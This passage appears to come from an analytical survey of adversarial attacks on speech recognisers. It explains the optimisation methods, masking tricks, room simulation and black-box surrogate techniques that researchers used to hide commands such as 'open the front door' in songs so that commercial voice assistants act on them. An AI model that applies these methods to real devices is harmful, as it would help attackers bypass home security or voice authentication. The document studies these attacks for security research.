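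With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, the method changed the label that a network called GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. With ε = 0.1, it produced an error rate of 87% on a set of small colour pictures. The explanation for these results is less certain than the results themselves. A network of this kind consists of many linear pieces joined at bends, and Goodfellow and colleagues' argument assumes that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test on image networks, in which the two lay on different pieces and the path in the adversarial direction crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. A speech recogniser that behaves non-linearly is therefore not necessarily different from an image classifier.

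### From one label to a whole sentence

An image classifier outputs one probability for each label, so it is easy to define a penalty for not answering with the attacker's chosen label, such as "ostrich". A speech recogniser has far too many possible transcripts to output a probability for each one. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that divides a recording into 50 frames a second. For every frame, it outputs a probability for each letter, for a space, and for a special "blank" character. The attacker wants a particular sentence, but nothing fixes which frame each letter should fall in.

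DeepSpeech's developers had the same problem in training, because they knew what each speaker had said but not exactly when. They used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which considers every possible alignment of the text with the audio. An alignment assigns one character or a blank to each frame. To turn it into text, software merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. A blank between the two o's in "door" keeps them from merging into "dor".

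Take the text "ab" and a recording of only three frames. Suppose the network gives "a" the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three frames, gives "b" 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and gives the blank 0.3 each time. Exactly five alignments produce "ab". With a dot for the blank, they are:

| Alignment | Probabilities of its characters | Product |
|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| a b b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.144 |
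| · a b | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.054 |
| a · b | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| a b · | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.072 |

The products add up to 0.486, which is the probability of "ab". In general, for a text t and a recording x,

Pr(t | x) = Σ<sub>π</sub> Π<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>) and CTC-Loss(x, t) = −log Pr(t | x),

where π runs over all alignments of t, π<sub>i</sub> is the character that an alignment puts in frame i, and y<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the network gives it there. The loss for "ab" is −log 0.486, or about 0.72 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the network were certain of "ab".

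The number of alignments grows very quickly. A second and a half of audio has 75 frames, and "unlock the front door" can be aligned with them in more than 10<sup>27</sup> ways. A program can still compute the sum in a moment without listing the alignments, by going through the frames in order and keeping one running total for each position in the text.

Developers train the network with the gradient of this loss, and a white-box attacker can use the same loss to alter the recording.

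### Carlini and Wagner's search

Carlini and Wagner wanted the quietest perturbation that would produce the target text. They measured loudness in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale, by the largest sample:

dB(x) = max<sub>i</sub> 20 · log₁₀ |x<sub>i</sub>| and dB<sub>x</sub>(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x).

The second quantity compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the original clip. It is negative when the perturbation is quieter, and each 20 dB decrease means a tenfold smaller amplitude. The ideal task is to minimise dB<sub>x</sub>(δ) while keeping the final transcript of x + δ exactly t.

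They had to change this form twice before a computer could solve it. The transcript, like an image label, changes in jumps, so they put the CTC loss in its place. The peak measure also caused trouble, because the search tended to swing back and forth around a solution without settling. They therefore minimised the total energy of the perturbation and imposed the peak as a separate limit, τ:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t) subject to dB<sub>x</sub>(δ) ≤ τ.

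The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to producing the target text relative to keeping the perturbation small. The search starts with a large τ. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers τ and continues from that perturbation, until it can't find another. At every step, the program traces the gradient from the loss back through the network and the feature calculation to the individual samples of the recording. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps.

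The attack succeeded on all of the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded sentences, for each of ten wrong target texts per clip. Success required the transcript to match the target exactly. The perturbation was on average 31 dB quieter than the clip, with a 95% range of 15 to 45 dB quieter. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics processor, or a few minutes per example when ten ran together. Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder.

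The CTC loss is not ideal for an attacker, because it can keep falling after the transcript is already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the network outputs "ABCX", some of the changes to the audio only make the "A" more like an "A". Carlini and Wagner therefore fixed the alignment that their attack had found and switched to a penalty that is zero in any frame where the wanted character is already the most probable. This lowered the average loudness of the perturbation to 38 dB below the clip. The improved examples were reliable only against greedy decoding, which takes the most probable character in each frame. Beam search, which compares several candidate transcripts, often produced a text close to the target but not identical to it.

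The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence, using a perturbation that averaged 20 dB below the music. Making it transcribe speech as silence was easier, and took a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech. So it is easier for an attacker to suppress a command than to insert one.

### What 31 decibels amounts to

A perturbation 31 dB below a clip's peak has about 2.8% of the peak's amplitude (10<sup>−31/20</sup> ≈ 0.028). Carlini and Wagner's "over 99.9% similar", which describes the altered audio in their abstract, seems to refer to power, since 0.028 squared is about 0.0008. In image research, a common limit on the change to any pixel value is 8/255 of the full range, or 20 · log₁₀(8/255) ≈ −30 dB, so the two figures look almost the same.

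The resemblance comes partly from how the figures are defined. A sound wave goes both above and below zero, so its full range is twice its peak, and a perturbation 31 dB below the peak is 37 dB below the full range. More importantly, neither figure measures how noticeable the perturbation is to a person. Suppose the loudest vowel in a clip peaks at 10,000 on the 16-bit scale. The perturbation may then reach 280 in any sample, including those in a pause where the recording stays within 20. The vowel may drown it out, but in the pause it can be fourteen times as large as the recorded sound. Image limits have a similar fault, since a faint pattern is easier to see in a clear sky than in leaves, but speech often has silences between words, where even a quiet hiss is audible.

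File formats also reflect how finely people hear. The smallest step in an 8-bit image is 48 dB below the full range, while the smallest step in 16-bit audio is 90 dB below the maximum. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) tests current recognisers with limits on the change that range from 0.02 down to 0.0001 of the maximum, or from 34 to 80 dB below it. An 8-bit image cannot store a change as small as the lowest of these limits.

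Audio researchers have largely accepted that they need another measure. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the clip with that of the perturbation, because limits on single samples are a poor guide to whether people can hear the change. The ratio still doesn't account for when the energy occurs or at what pitch. *Disappeared Command* (2022) notes that attacks designed for images leave audible traces when used on audio, and attributes the larger perturbations partly to the high dimensionality of voice data. That explanation is doubtful, because on Goodfellow and colleagues' account more dimensions should make an attack easier, and a short clip has fewer samples than a typical photograph has pixel values.

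### Hiding the change behind louder sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if their frequencies are close together. For example, a faint tone at 1,100 hertz may be audible in a silent room but not alongside a strong tone at 1,000 hertz. Psychologists call this masking, and have measured how loud a sound must be for people to hear it over another. MP3 compression uses these measurements to determine which parts of a recording can be stored less accurately.

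Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the MP3 thresholds to decide where to put a perturbation. They calculated a threshold H(t, k) for each moment t and frequency k of the original clip, and tried to keep the level of the change, D(t, k), below it:

D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) for all t and k.

At each step, the search scaled down the gradient wherever the change had little room left under the threshold. Strict thresholds made the attack difficult, so the search also let the change exceed them by a set number of decibels, λ.

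The attack targeted Kaldi, a widely used recogniser in which a neural network estimates the probability of speech sounds and an older statistical model assembles them into words. The researchers measured success by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference text. The reference was the attacker's sentence, so a low rate meant a successful attack. Without thresholds, the rate was 1.4% after 500 steps, but the noise was obvious. With thresholds and λ = 20, the rate rose to 64%. Choosing the best timing for the target words within the clip lowered it to 36% and made the noise quieter.

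With up to 5,000 steps, 91% to 98% of attacks succeeded completely, depending on the settings. The 98% rate was for speech with λ = 40, which let the change rise well above the thresholds. In a listening test, 22 people transcribed altered and unaltered clips with the same error rate, 12.6%, and nobody made out the hidden command. However, when listeners compared sound quality directly, they usually rated the original higher, so the thresholds hid the noise only partly.

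Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to inaudible changes. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that produces its text one piece after another and does not use CTC, by minimising

ℓ<sub>net</sub>(f(x + δ), t) + α · ℓ<sub>θ</sub>(x, δ).

The first term is the network's penalty for not producing the target text. The second is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold, counted as zero wherever the perturbation stays below it. Minimising both from the start proved difficult, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that worked, much as Carlini and Wagner had done, and then moved its energy under the threshold. In this second stage they dropped the limit on the perturbation's peak, raised α whenever the attack still succeeded, and lowered it when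 the attack kept failing.

Qin and colleagues' attack succeeded on all 1,000 clips they tried, which came from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. Lingvo got only 59% of sentences entirely right on the unaltered clips, so it reproduced the attacker's sentences more reliably than the speakers' own. Qin and colleagues also recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones, and included examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method for comparison.

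| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered clip | Qin and colleagues' attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard some noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Listeners asked which of two clips sounded more natural chose the original over Qin and colleagues' version 66% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A person who hears the altered clip once, without the original, would probably not notice anything. The same test confirms that a perturbation of the size Carlini and Wagner reported is often audible.

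Later work has not made inaudible attacks routine. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, combined the CTC loss with a masking penalty for an attack that also had to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. Listeners still heard noise, and raising the penalty's weight increased the number of steps so quickly that Protopopov stopped well short of the planned weight. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks software that converts sound into units for a language model. Its stated goal is only to keep the recording usable, not to make the perturbation truly imperceptible, and the perturbation is about as loud as the background in a café.

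Masking, a property of human hearing, makes attacks on speech look very different from attacks on images. It determines which perturbations an attacker can hide from a listener, but the recogniser may make the same mistake whether or not a person hears the noise. Better knowledge of human vision could change image attacks in the same way, as Qin and colleagues suggest when they criticise the field's reliance on simple measures of perturbation size.

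### Sentences, timing and features

Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step on images, failed to produce targeted adversarial examples for DeepSpeech, which could point to a separate mechanism. They compared the CTC loss along two paths from the original clip. Along the fast gradient sign direction, the loss fell faster at first but soon levelled off far above the value needed for the target text. Along the path towards an adversarial example found by a longer search, it fell more slowly at first but eventually reached that value. They attributed the failure to the non-linear feature calculation and the many repeated passes through the network, and called the result preliminary evidence that audio adversarial examples have different properties from image ones.

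However, this comparison mixes the difference between images and speech with the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. The well-known one-step results on images are for untargeted attacks, and Carlini and Wagner found that the one-step method also works on speech when any wrong transcript counts as success. Producing a chosen sentence is harder because the attack has to change dozens of frames in a coordinated way, while an attack on an image classifier has to change only one answer.

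Speaker recognition helps to separate the effect of audio input from the effect of sentence output. A speaker recogniser takes the same kind of recording as a speech recogniser, but outputs one name, or a yes or no, as an image classifier would. The first successful adversarial attack on a speaker recogniser, in 2018, used the fast gradient sign method, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). *DUAP* (2026) describes a perturbation meant to mislead both kinds of system across many recordings, and reports that speech recognition required a much larger change than speaker recognition. Both results suggest that much of the extra difficulty of attacking speech recognition comes from the length of the output, and would also affect an image system that had to produce a sentence.

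A transcript is a sequence, which also gives attackers options that they don't have with an image classifier's single label. Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, writes its transcript piece by piece and ends it with a special marker. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) confirms that a short adversarial sound can make Whisper produce this marker too early, so that the rest of the speech is missing from the transcript. The attacker is still raising the probability of one chosen output, as in an attack on an image classifier.

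Timing is a more practical difference. An attacker can see all of a stored picture before altering it, but doesn't know what a live speaker will say next. *GhostPrefix* (2026) points out that most audio attacks also assume that the perturbation lines up exactly with the speech, which is hard to arrange live. One solution is to play a short adversarial sound before the speaker begins. Xie and colleagues instead used a language model to guess the speaker's next words from the last few seconds of speech, and a second network to generate a matching perturbation in about 0.6 seconds. These obstacles matter for the threat-model view because they limit what an attacker can do in a given situation, but they don't explain much about why the recogniser errs.

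The remaining difference is that most image networks take in pixel values more or less directly, whereas DeepSpeech and Whisper receive features calculated from the audio, and the calculation discards information. That loss does not seem to cause the flaw, because attackers use the same methods to mislead wav2vec 2.0, a widely used design from Meta that takes in the waveform directly. Schönherr and colleagues also showed that the usual feature calculation hardly hinders the search for an adversarial example. Each of its operations has a known derivative, so the attacker can treat them as extra layers of the network.

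### Results on current recognisers

The parallel with images also holds for speech recognisers newer than DeepSpeech and Kaldi. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tested both Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masking version on four kinds of recogniser, including Whisper and one built on wav2vec 2.0. The recognisers differ in structure and training loss, but the attacks used the same principle on all four, with a loss suited to each.

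Pizarro and colleagues also found that the adversarial examples were less likely to work when the recogniser rounded its internal numbers differently. The rounding barely affected ordinary speech. Whisper's word error rate on clean recordings, for example, stayed at about 2% under all three number formats they tried. The attacks depend on precise changes that a small disturbance can spoil. Carlini and Wagner had seen the same fragility in attacks on DeepSpeech, which could be undone by random noise too weak to alter the transcript of a normal clip. They could make their examples survive such noise, but only by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder. Researchers had already tried changing numerical precision to protect image classifiers, so this fragility is another similarity between speech and image attacks.

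Xie and colleagues' live, untargeted attack raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate from 2% to nearly 36%, using a perturbation with 1% of the energy of the speech it covered. It raised the error rate more than a conventional gradient search that could use the entire recording in advance. An attacker with the whole recording could always choose the same perturbation, so the conventional search probably stopped at a poor solution, and the true worst case is probably higher than either attack achieved.

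The fast gradient sign method still works on recent systems, at least for untargeted attacks. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) applied it to four recognisers. At the largest setting, ε = 0.06, the word error rate rose from 3% to 45% for a wav2vec model, and from 2% to 38% for Distil-Whisper large-v3, a compressed version of a large Whisper model. For the Whisper models, the attack altered the features rather than the waveform, so it is unclear whether a real recording could produce the same input.

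Their loudness figures are also unreliable. The method changes every value by exactly ε, so raising ε tenfold must lower the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 dB. The reported ratio falls by only 9.5 dB between ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, so the settings and the ratios cannot both be right. The results show that one-step attacks still cause errors, but not how quiet such attacks can be.

Aravindhan G and colleagues also list a few targeted examples made with a multi-step search. In one, Distil-Whisper transcribed "Okay google, call 911" as "call 999", with a signal-to-noise ratio of 31 dB. Turning an unrelated sentence from a novel into "Google cancel my schedule" took a much louder perturbation, with a ratio of 15 dB. They give no success rate for these attacks, so the examples show only that such errors are possible.

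Some recent attacks generate new speech instead of adding faint noise to a recording. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the attacker changes an internal representation of the speech and then uses a vocoder, a program that generates sound from such a representation, to produce a new recording. The result resembles natural speech, but its individual audio samples need not be close to the original's. As in an attack on an image, the attacker still follows a gradient towards a wrong answer, but the method weakens any definition of the flaw that relies on the size of a perturbation. CWE-1039's description fits such a recording better than its title does, because the description covers constructed inputs as well as modified ones.

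### One mechanism or two

The experiments support the algorithm view to a limited extent. In both speech and image recognisers, a surprisingly small change to an ordinary input can produce a wrong answer. Random noise seldom produces such a change, but a gradient search finds one easily. This holds across several designs and training losses, whether or not the recogniser calculates features first. An entry that covered images but excluded speech would therefore separate cases that look alike in the respects researchers have tested. However, the evidence does not favour the algorithm view over the recognition view, because all of these systems are learned and all take complex inputs.

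Two mechanisms could also produce similar symptoms. A fair test would vary the medium and the type of output separately. Handwriting recognition software can also use CTC, so researchers could try a one-step targeted attack on a handwriting reader and on a speech recogniser of similar design. If the attack failed on both, the character-sequence output would explain Carlini and Wagner's result. If it succeeded only on handwriting, that would strengthen the case that sound, or the way recognisers process it, introduces its own weakness.

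Repairs could provide stronger evidence about whether the two weaknesses share a cause. If a change in training made an image network resist all perturbations that people fail to notice, and protected a speech network equally well, a shared cause would be likely. If the speech network stayed vulnerable and needed a different repair, developers would be dealing with two mistakes, even though attackers used one method for both. In 2018, when researchers had tested defences only on images, Carlini and Wagner similarly argued that a defence that truly makes a neural network robust should work on every kind of input.

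An older kind of attack is the best existing candidate for a separate mechanism. In 2016 Carlini and several colleagues built "hidden voice commands", harsh noises that a recogniser transcribed as speech although most listeners could not understand them. They worked backwards from the features to a sound that would produce them, and the recogniser they attacked contained no neural network. The attack seems to exploit the information that the features discard, rather than a decision boundary close to a normal recording. If recognisers that work directly on the waveform resisted these noises but not small perturbations, the two attacks would need different remedies. A developer could then prevent the hidden commands by choosing better features, and a base-level entry under CWE-1039 could describe that kind of specific, avoidable mistake.

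## Do the attacks succeed against real voice products?

In most attacks described so far, the attacker knew the model's parameters and gave the recogniser an altered audio file. A burglar outside a voice-controlled door usually has neither advantage. Researchers have since succeeded without these advantages, and some of their attacks have made commercial assistants carry out commands. These results answer part of the threat-model view's objection, but most of the successes came at short range, many needed repeated attempts, and listeners often noticed something wrong with the sound.

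### What a room does to a perturbation

A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, and a small one hardly reproduces deep bass at all. Part of the sound travels straight to the microphone, and the rest arrives slightly later, after bouncing off walls and furniture. The microphone is also more sensitive to some frequencies than others, and it picks up background noise such as traffic and conversation.

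Engineers describe the echoes by an impulse response, which is what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. Let z be the signal that the loudspeaker plays, and h<sub>k</sub> the strength of the sound that arrives k samples after the start of the click. The microphone then records

y<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> h<sub>k</sub> z<sub>n−k</sub> + noise.

At 16,000 samples a second, an echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 160 samples late. Each recorded sample therefore mixes values of the perturbation from many moments. Echoes can also cancel parts of the sound. A tone of 1,000 hertz almost disappears if an equally strong echo takes a path 17 centimetres longer, because the echo arrives half a cycle late. Moving the loudspeaker changes which frequencies disappear.

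Recognisers usually cope with speech in an ordinary room, since developers train them on varied recordings. But a perturbation that an attacker has optimised as a file depends on exact sample values, which the room changes. The usual remedy is to include the room in the search. The attacker rarely knows the exact room, so the program simulates many and looks for one perturbation that works in all of them:

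minimise Σ<sub>r</sub> CTC-Loss(h<sub>r</sub> ∗ (x + δ), t).

Here r runs over the simulated rooms, h<sub>r</sub> is the impulse response of room r, and ∗ stands for the mixing in the previous formula. A change to the sound that helps in one room but hurts in the others raises the total, so the search tends to reject it. The remaining changes are less delicate but usually louder.

### Commands hidden in songs

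In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands such as "Echo open the front door" in pop songs. They attacked Kaldi and had access to its parameters. Instead of simulating rooms, they added random noise to the song during the search, so that the perturbation had to work despite the noise.

Yuan and colleagues made more than 200 clips from 26 songs and 12 commands, and Kaldi transcribed all the commands correctly when it received the clips as audio files. The perturbation had between 1% and 4% of the song's energy. They knew of no product that used Kaldi, so for the over-the-air test they simulated one by recording the songs with an iPhone from 1.5 metres away in a meeting room and having Kaldi transcribe the recordings. The success rate ranged from 60% to 96% across two commands and three loudspeakers. This rate is the share of the command's words that Kaldi got right.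 It is a more lenient measure than Carlini and Wagner's exact match, and a real lock might ignore a command with one wrong word.

The versions for playing aloud were also much noisier. Their signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 dB, so the perturbation had about 70% of the song's energy. Yuan and colleagues asked 204 people online to listen. On average, 65% heard something abnormal in these versions, compared with 15% to 28% for the file versions, depending on the type of music. Yet nobody could identify a command, and 40% thought that the noise came from the loudspeaker or sounded like a radio. That may be enough for an attacker, because people who explain the noise this way have little reason to suspect an attack.

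The same songs partly transferred to iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese recogniser whose parameters Yuan and colleagues did not have. It transcribed "open the door" and "good night" correctly, but its phone app never recognised "airplane mode on". The app also recognised "open the door" from a YouTube video and a simulated FM broadcast. In the YouTube test, the phone had to be within half a metre of the loudspeaker. The app only turned speech into text, so it did not act on the commands. None of the songs worked on DeepSpeech.

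### More than 700 simulated rooms

Protopopov's 2026 attack on wav2vec 2.0 used room simulation on a larger scale. A program generated over 700 versions of a room containing a sofa and a curtain, with the walls, loudspeaker and microphone in different positions. The search also simulated the limited frequency range of cheap loudspeakers and microphones. It needed random shifts in timing because the attacker cannot control where the recogniser starts cutting the recording into windows.

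Protopopov played each finished example ten times through a portable loudspeaker, recorded it with a laptop, and counted only exact transcripts as successes. The masking penalty, which pushes the perturbation below the threshold of hearing, had a weight of 0 or 0.15.

| What the search simulated | Successes without masking | Successes with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, rooms and timing shifts | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
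| Rooms and timing shifts | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Devices and rooms | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Devices and timing shifts | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Room simulation mattered most. Without it, wav2vec got at least 86% of the words wrong, compared with 9% for the best example that used it. Simulation only approximates a real room, however. The first unmasked example produced the target text in every simulated room but failed all ten times in a real one.

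Protopopov found that masking made the attack more reliable and called this an unexpected side effect. Masking makes the perturbation quieter, which one would expect to make the attack less reliable. However, the longer search may explain the result just as well. The program raised the masking weight only after an example had worked in every simulated room, and then continued searching. The best masked example therefore took 11.5 hours to make, compared with one hour for its unmasked counterpart. Separating the two explanations would require running the unmasked search for the same length of time.

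In these tests, making the sound less noticeable took more computing time and did not lower the success rate. But the noise was still audible at a weight of 0.15, far below the planned weight of 1, and 10,000 steps of the search took two days. Even the best example required access to the model's parameters and failed in six plays out of ten.

### Attacks from outside the model

The parameters of most commercial assistants are secret, but an attacker can still send sounds to an assistant and observe its responses. This is called a query attack. If the service returns a confidence score with each answer, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one audio sample at a time slightly and checking whether the score improves. A 1.5-second command has 24,000 samples, so testing each one would take at least 24,000 queries for a single step. Attackers therefore change many samples at once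 in random directions and keep the changes that help. If the service returns only a transcript, they can start with a clip that already produces the command and gradually make it more like a harmless clip while keeping the transcript the same.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how many queries earlier attacks needed. One that used a model's scores needed about 300,000 queries, and one that used only final transcripts needed about 10,000. Queries cost money, and the service's operator could notice thousands of almost identical clips.

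A substitute model, often called a surrogate, can reduce the number of queries. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, built one for each of four speech services, from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. They sent each service about 1,500 clips of computer-generated commands, varied in speed and background noise, and trained its surrogate on the answers. The surrogate imitated the service well on those commands but captured little else about speech. They therefore altered each song using the surrogate and the Kaldi model from the CommanderSong attack in turn.

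Chen and colleagues then played the songs to Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo, with ten commands for each. IBM had no such device, so a phone recorded the songs and IBM's service transcribed them. The attack succeeded for 49 of the 50 commands, or 98%, including "Echo, open my door". But they counted a command as successful if it worked at least twice in up to 30 plays, so the chance that any single play would open a door was much lower. Of the 50 commands, 38 worked in more than a third of the plays. In a separate test of eight commands, with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres from the device, the songs worked in 46 of 80 plays. The range was two metres for "turn off the light" on an Echo and half a metre for a command to Cortana.

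The same test included simpler alternatives. Computer-generated speech played on its own worked all 80 times. Chen and colleagues also mixed this speech into the songs at a volume that gave roughly the same success rate as their attack, and asked 70 people to listen to both versions.

| Listeners' judgement, on average | Adversarial song | Song mixed with ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| Normal music | 17.5% | 2.9% |
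| Noise in the song | 66.4% | 3.2% |
| Somebody talking | 16.1% | 93.9% |
| Recognised over half the command at first hearing | 0% | 42.9% |

This is good evidence against the objection that attackers would always use something simpler. A burglar who wanted to hide the command from people in the room would do better with the adversarial song, although most listeners would notice that it sounded odd. The survey may still overestimate how well the songs hide commands from people who regularly use the device. The *Devil's Whisper* website warns that a hidden command becomes easier to understand once a listener knows what it is, so someone who tells an Echo to open the door every evening may recognise the phrase more readily than a stranger taking an online survey.

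A recording that works when an attacker prepares it may also fail later because the product has been updated. Seven of the songs worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. Chen and colleagues suspect that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it, because seven of eight ordinary commands mixed with songs also failed.

### Why audio examples transfer poorly

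Chen and colleagues had to imitate each service because adversarial examples do not transfer well. When they trained a surrogate on about 5,100 queries and used it without the second model, only a quarter of the test commands worked on Google's service. An earlier attack on image services had succeeded more than 90% of the time with 800 queries.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, found that their gradient-based attacks were extremely unlikely to transfer between speech recognisers. The attacks failed to transfer even between two copies with the same design, training data, settings and random seed. Such copies can still differ slightly because training on graphics processors seldom repeats exactly. They argued that speech therefore needs its own research on attacks and defences.

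Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of a recogniser at a time (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). With DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed. They therefore built a much smaller recogniser for the spoken digits from one to nine, trained five copies, and made 4,050 targeted examples. They counted an example as transferred if another copy output the attacker's chosen digit.

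| Change to the small recogniser | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of hand-designed audio features | 60% |
| No recurrent layer, the part that carries information from one moment to the next | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of a character for each frame | 99% |
| A larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

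The form of the output greatly affected transfer. A targeted example transfers only if the second model outputs the right character at every point in the sequence, and one error can spoil the command. If the model has an independent 0.9 probability of outputting the attacker's character at each of 20 points, it gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time.

This supports the earlier suspicion that speech is harder to attack mainly because a transcript is a sequence. Using sound did not prevent attacks from transferring, and in this experiment attacks on sound transferred better than attacks on pictures. The comparison with pictures is weak, however, because Abdullah and colleagues turned each picture into one long row of pixels and calculated audio features from it as if it were a recording, which ordinary image classifiers don't do.

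Other researchers attribute the near-zero transfer rates more to the attacks than to the recognisers. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the examples in the 2020 tests fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that making an example robust may matter more than how similar the two models are. The CommanderSong clips support this, since the search that produced them included noise and some of them transferred to iFLYTEK. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that targeted examples do transfer between newer recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0, that first learn from recordings without transcripts. The near-zero rates therefore apply to certain recognisers and attacks, and product designers should not rely on them as protection.

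### Later attacks on commercial recognisers

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms* (2021) describes an attack that requires no queries. It had an average success rate of 52% when played through the air to Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, iFLYTEK and Amazon Echo. The perturbation had about 11% of the energy of the original clip, so it was probably audible.

Fang and colleagues' ZQ-Attack also sends no queries. It uses several surrogates with different designs, on the theory that a perturbation that fools them all is likely to fool an unfamiliar recogniser. It first adds computer-generated speech of the command, as quiet as possible, to the harmless clip. It then adjusts the mixture on each surrogate in turn, using results from the earlier ones. ZQ-Attack succeeded on all its targets: 16 open recognisers, four online services and, over the air, two commercial voice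 devices. On average, the perturbation had 0.6% of the clip's energy for the online services and 2.6% for the devices.

These are the strongest published success rates for a targeted attack without queries, but it is unclear what the attack exploits. If the perturbation still resembles the spoken command, the recogniser may partly be picking up faint speech that is really there. A listener with good hearing might hear it too, and an energy ratio does not show whether they would. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, criticise ZQ-Attack for not preserving sound quality well. Playing the same clip with only the quiet speech added, before any optimisation, would be a useful control.

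Jin and colleagues use adversarial examples to protect people from eavesdroppers who transcribe calls automatically. Their system, AudioShield, re-creates the user's speech with a small change to its internal representation, so that a person can understand it but a recogniser cannot transcribe it. The attack is untargeted, so any badly wrong transcript counts as a success. They prepared the change on one open recogniser and tested it on services from Google, Amazon, iFLYTEK and Alibaba. These services normally got fewer than 5% of words wrong. With AudioShield, they got at least half the characters wrong in between 78% and 91% of clips, excluding clips for which a service returned nothing.

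Jin and colleagues also played ten clips to each of three voice assistants from 10, 20 and 50 centimetres, and took the best result of three plays.

| Assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Apple Siri | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The change was easy to hear. In a survey with 49 valid responses, listeners rated the sound quality 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with less than 1.6 for each of three earlier methods. A user may accept poor quality in return for privacy, but a burglar who needs to avoid attention may not. Whether the wrong transcript is a security problem again depends on policy. It harms a company that monitors its traders' calls but protects a caller who has not agreed to monitoring.

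The feature-vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which also generates new speech instead of adding noise, sounded much better. Ten volunteers could not tell the altered clip from the original in 86% of pairs. When they wrote down what they heard, they got only 5.5% of the words wrong. Examples made with a small version of Whisper as the surrogate raised the word error rate to 53% on a large version and to 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. When 100 sentences were played through a loudspeaker and recorded by smartphones, the error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech. The attack is untargeted, so it could corrupt a transcript without anyone noticing, but the attacker cannot use it to issue a chosen command, such as one to open a door. The researchers did not test any commercial service.

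An attack with ZQ-Attack's success rate and the feature-vocoder attack's sound quality would be a serious threat. *Hearing Without Noticing?* comes closer than most, with an attack that hides targeted commands in carefully chosen music. The paper reports that this attack outperformed earlier ones on five commercial services and three voice assistants. In a study with 200 people, 55.6% took the clips for ordinary audio when they were played through a loudspeaker. That was over 20% better than existing methods, but nearly half of the listeners still found something unusual.

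### Voice authentication and speech language models

Some products use a voice as a password. A neural network reduces a recording x to a list of numbers, v(x), which is often called a voiceprint. Software compares it with the voiceprint v₀ that the owner recorded earlier, and accepts the speaker if

similarity(v(x), v₀) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. An attacker looks for a perturbation that lifts the similarity above τ. A wrong transcript is harmless unless some other software acts on it, but here the wrong answer itself grants access. MITRE's parent entry on incorrect comparison fits this case well.

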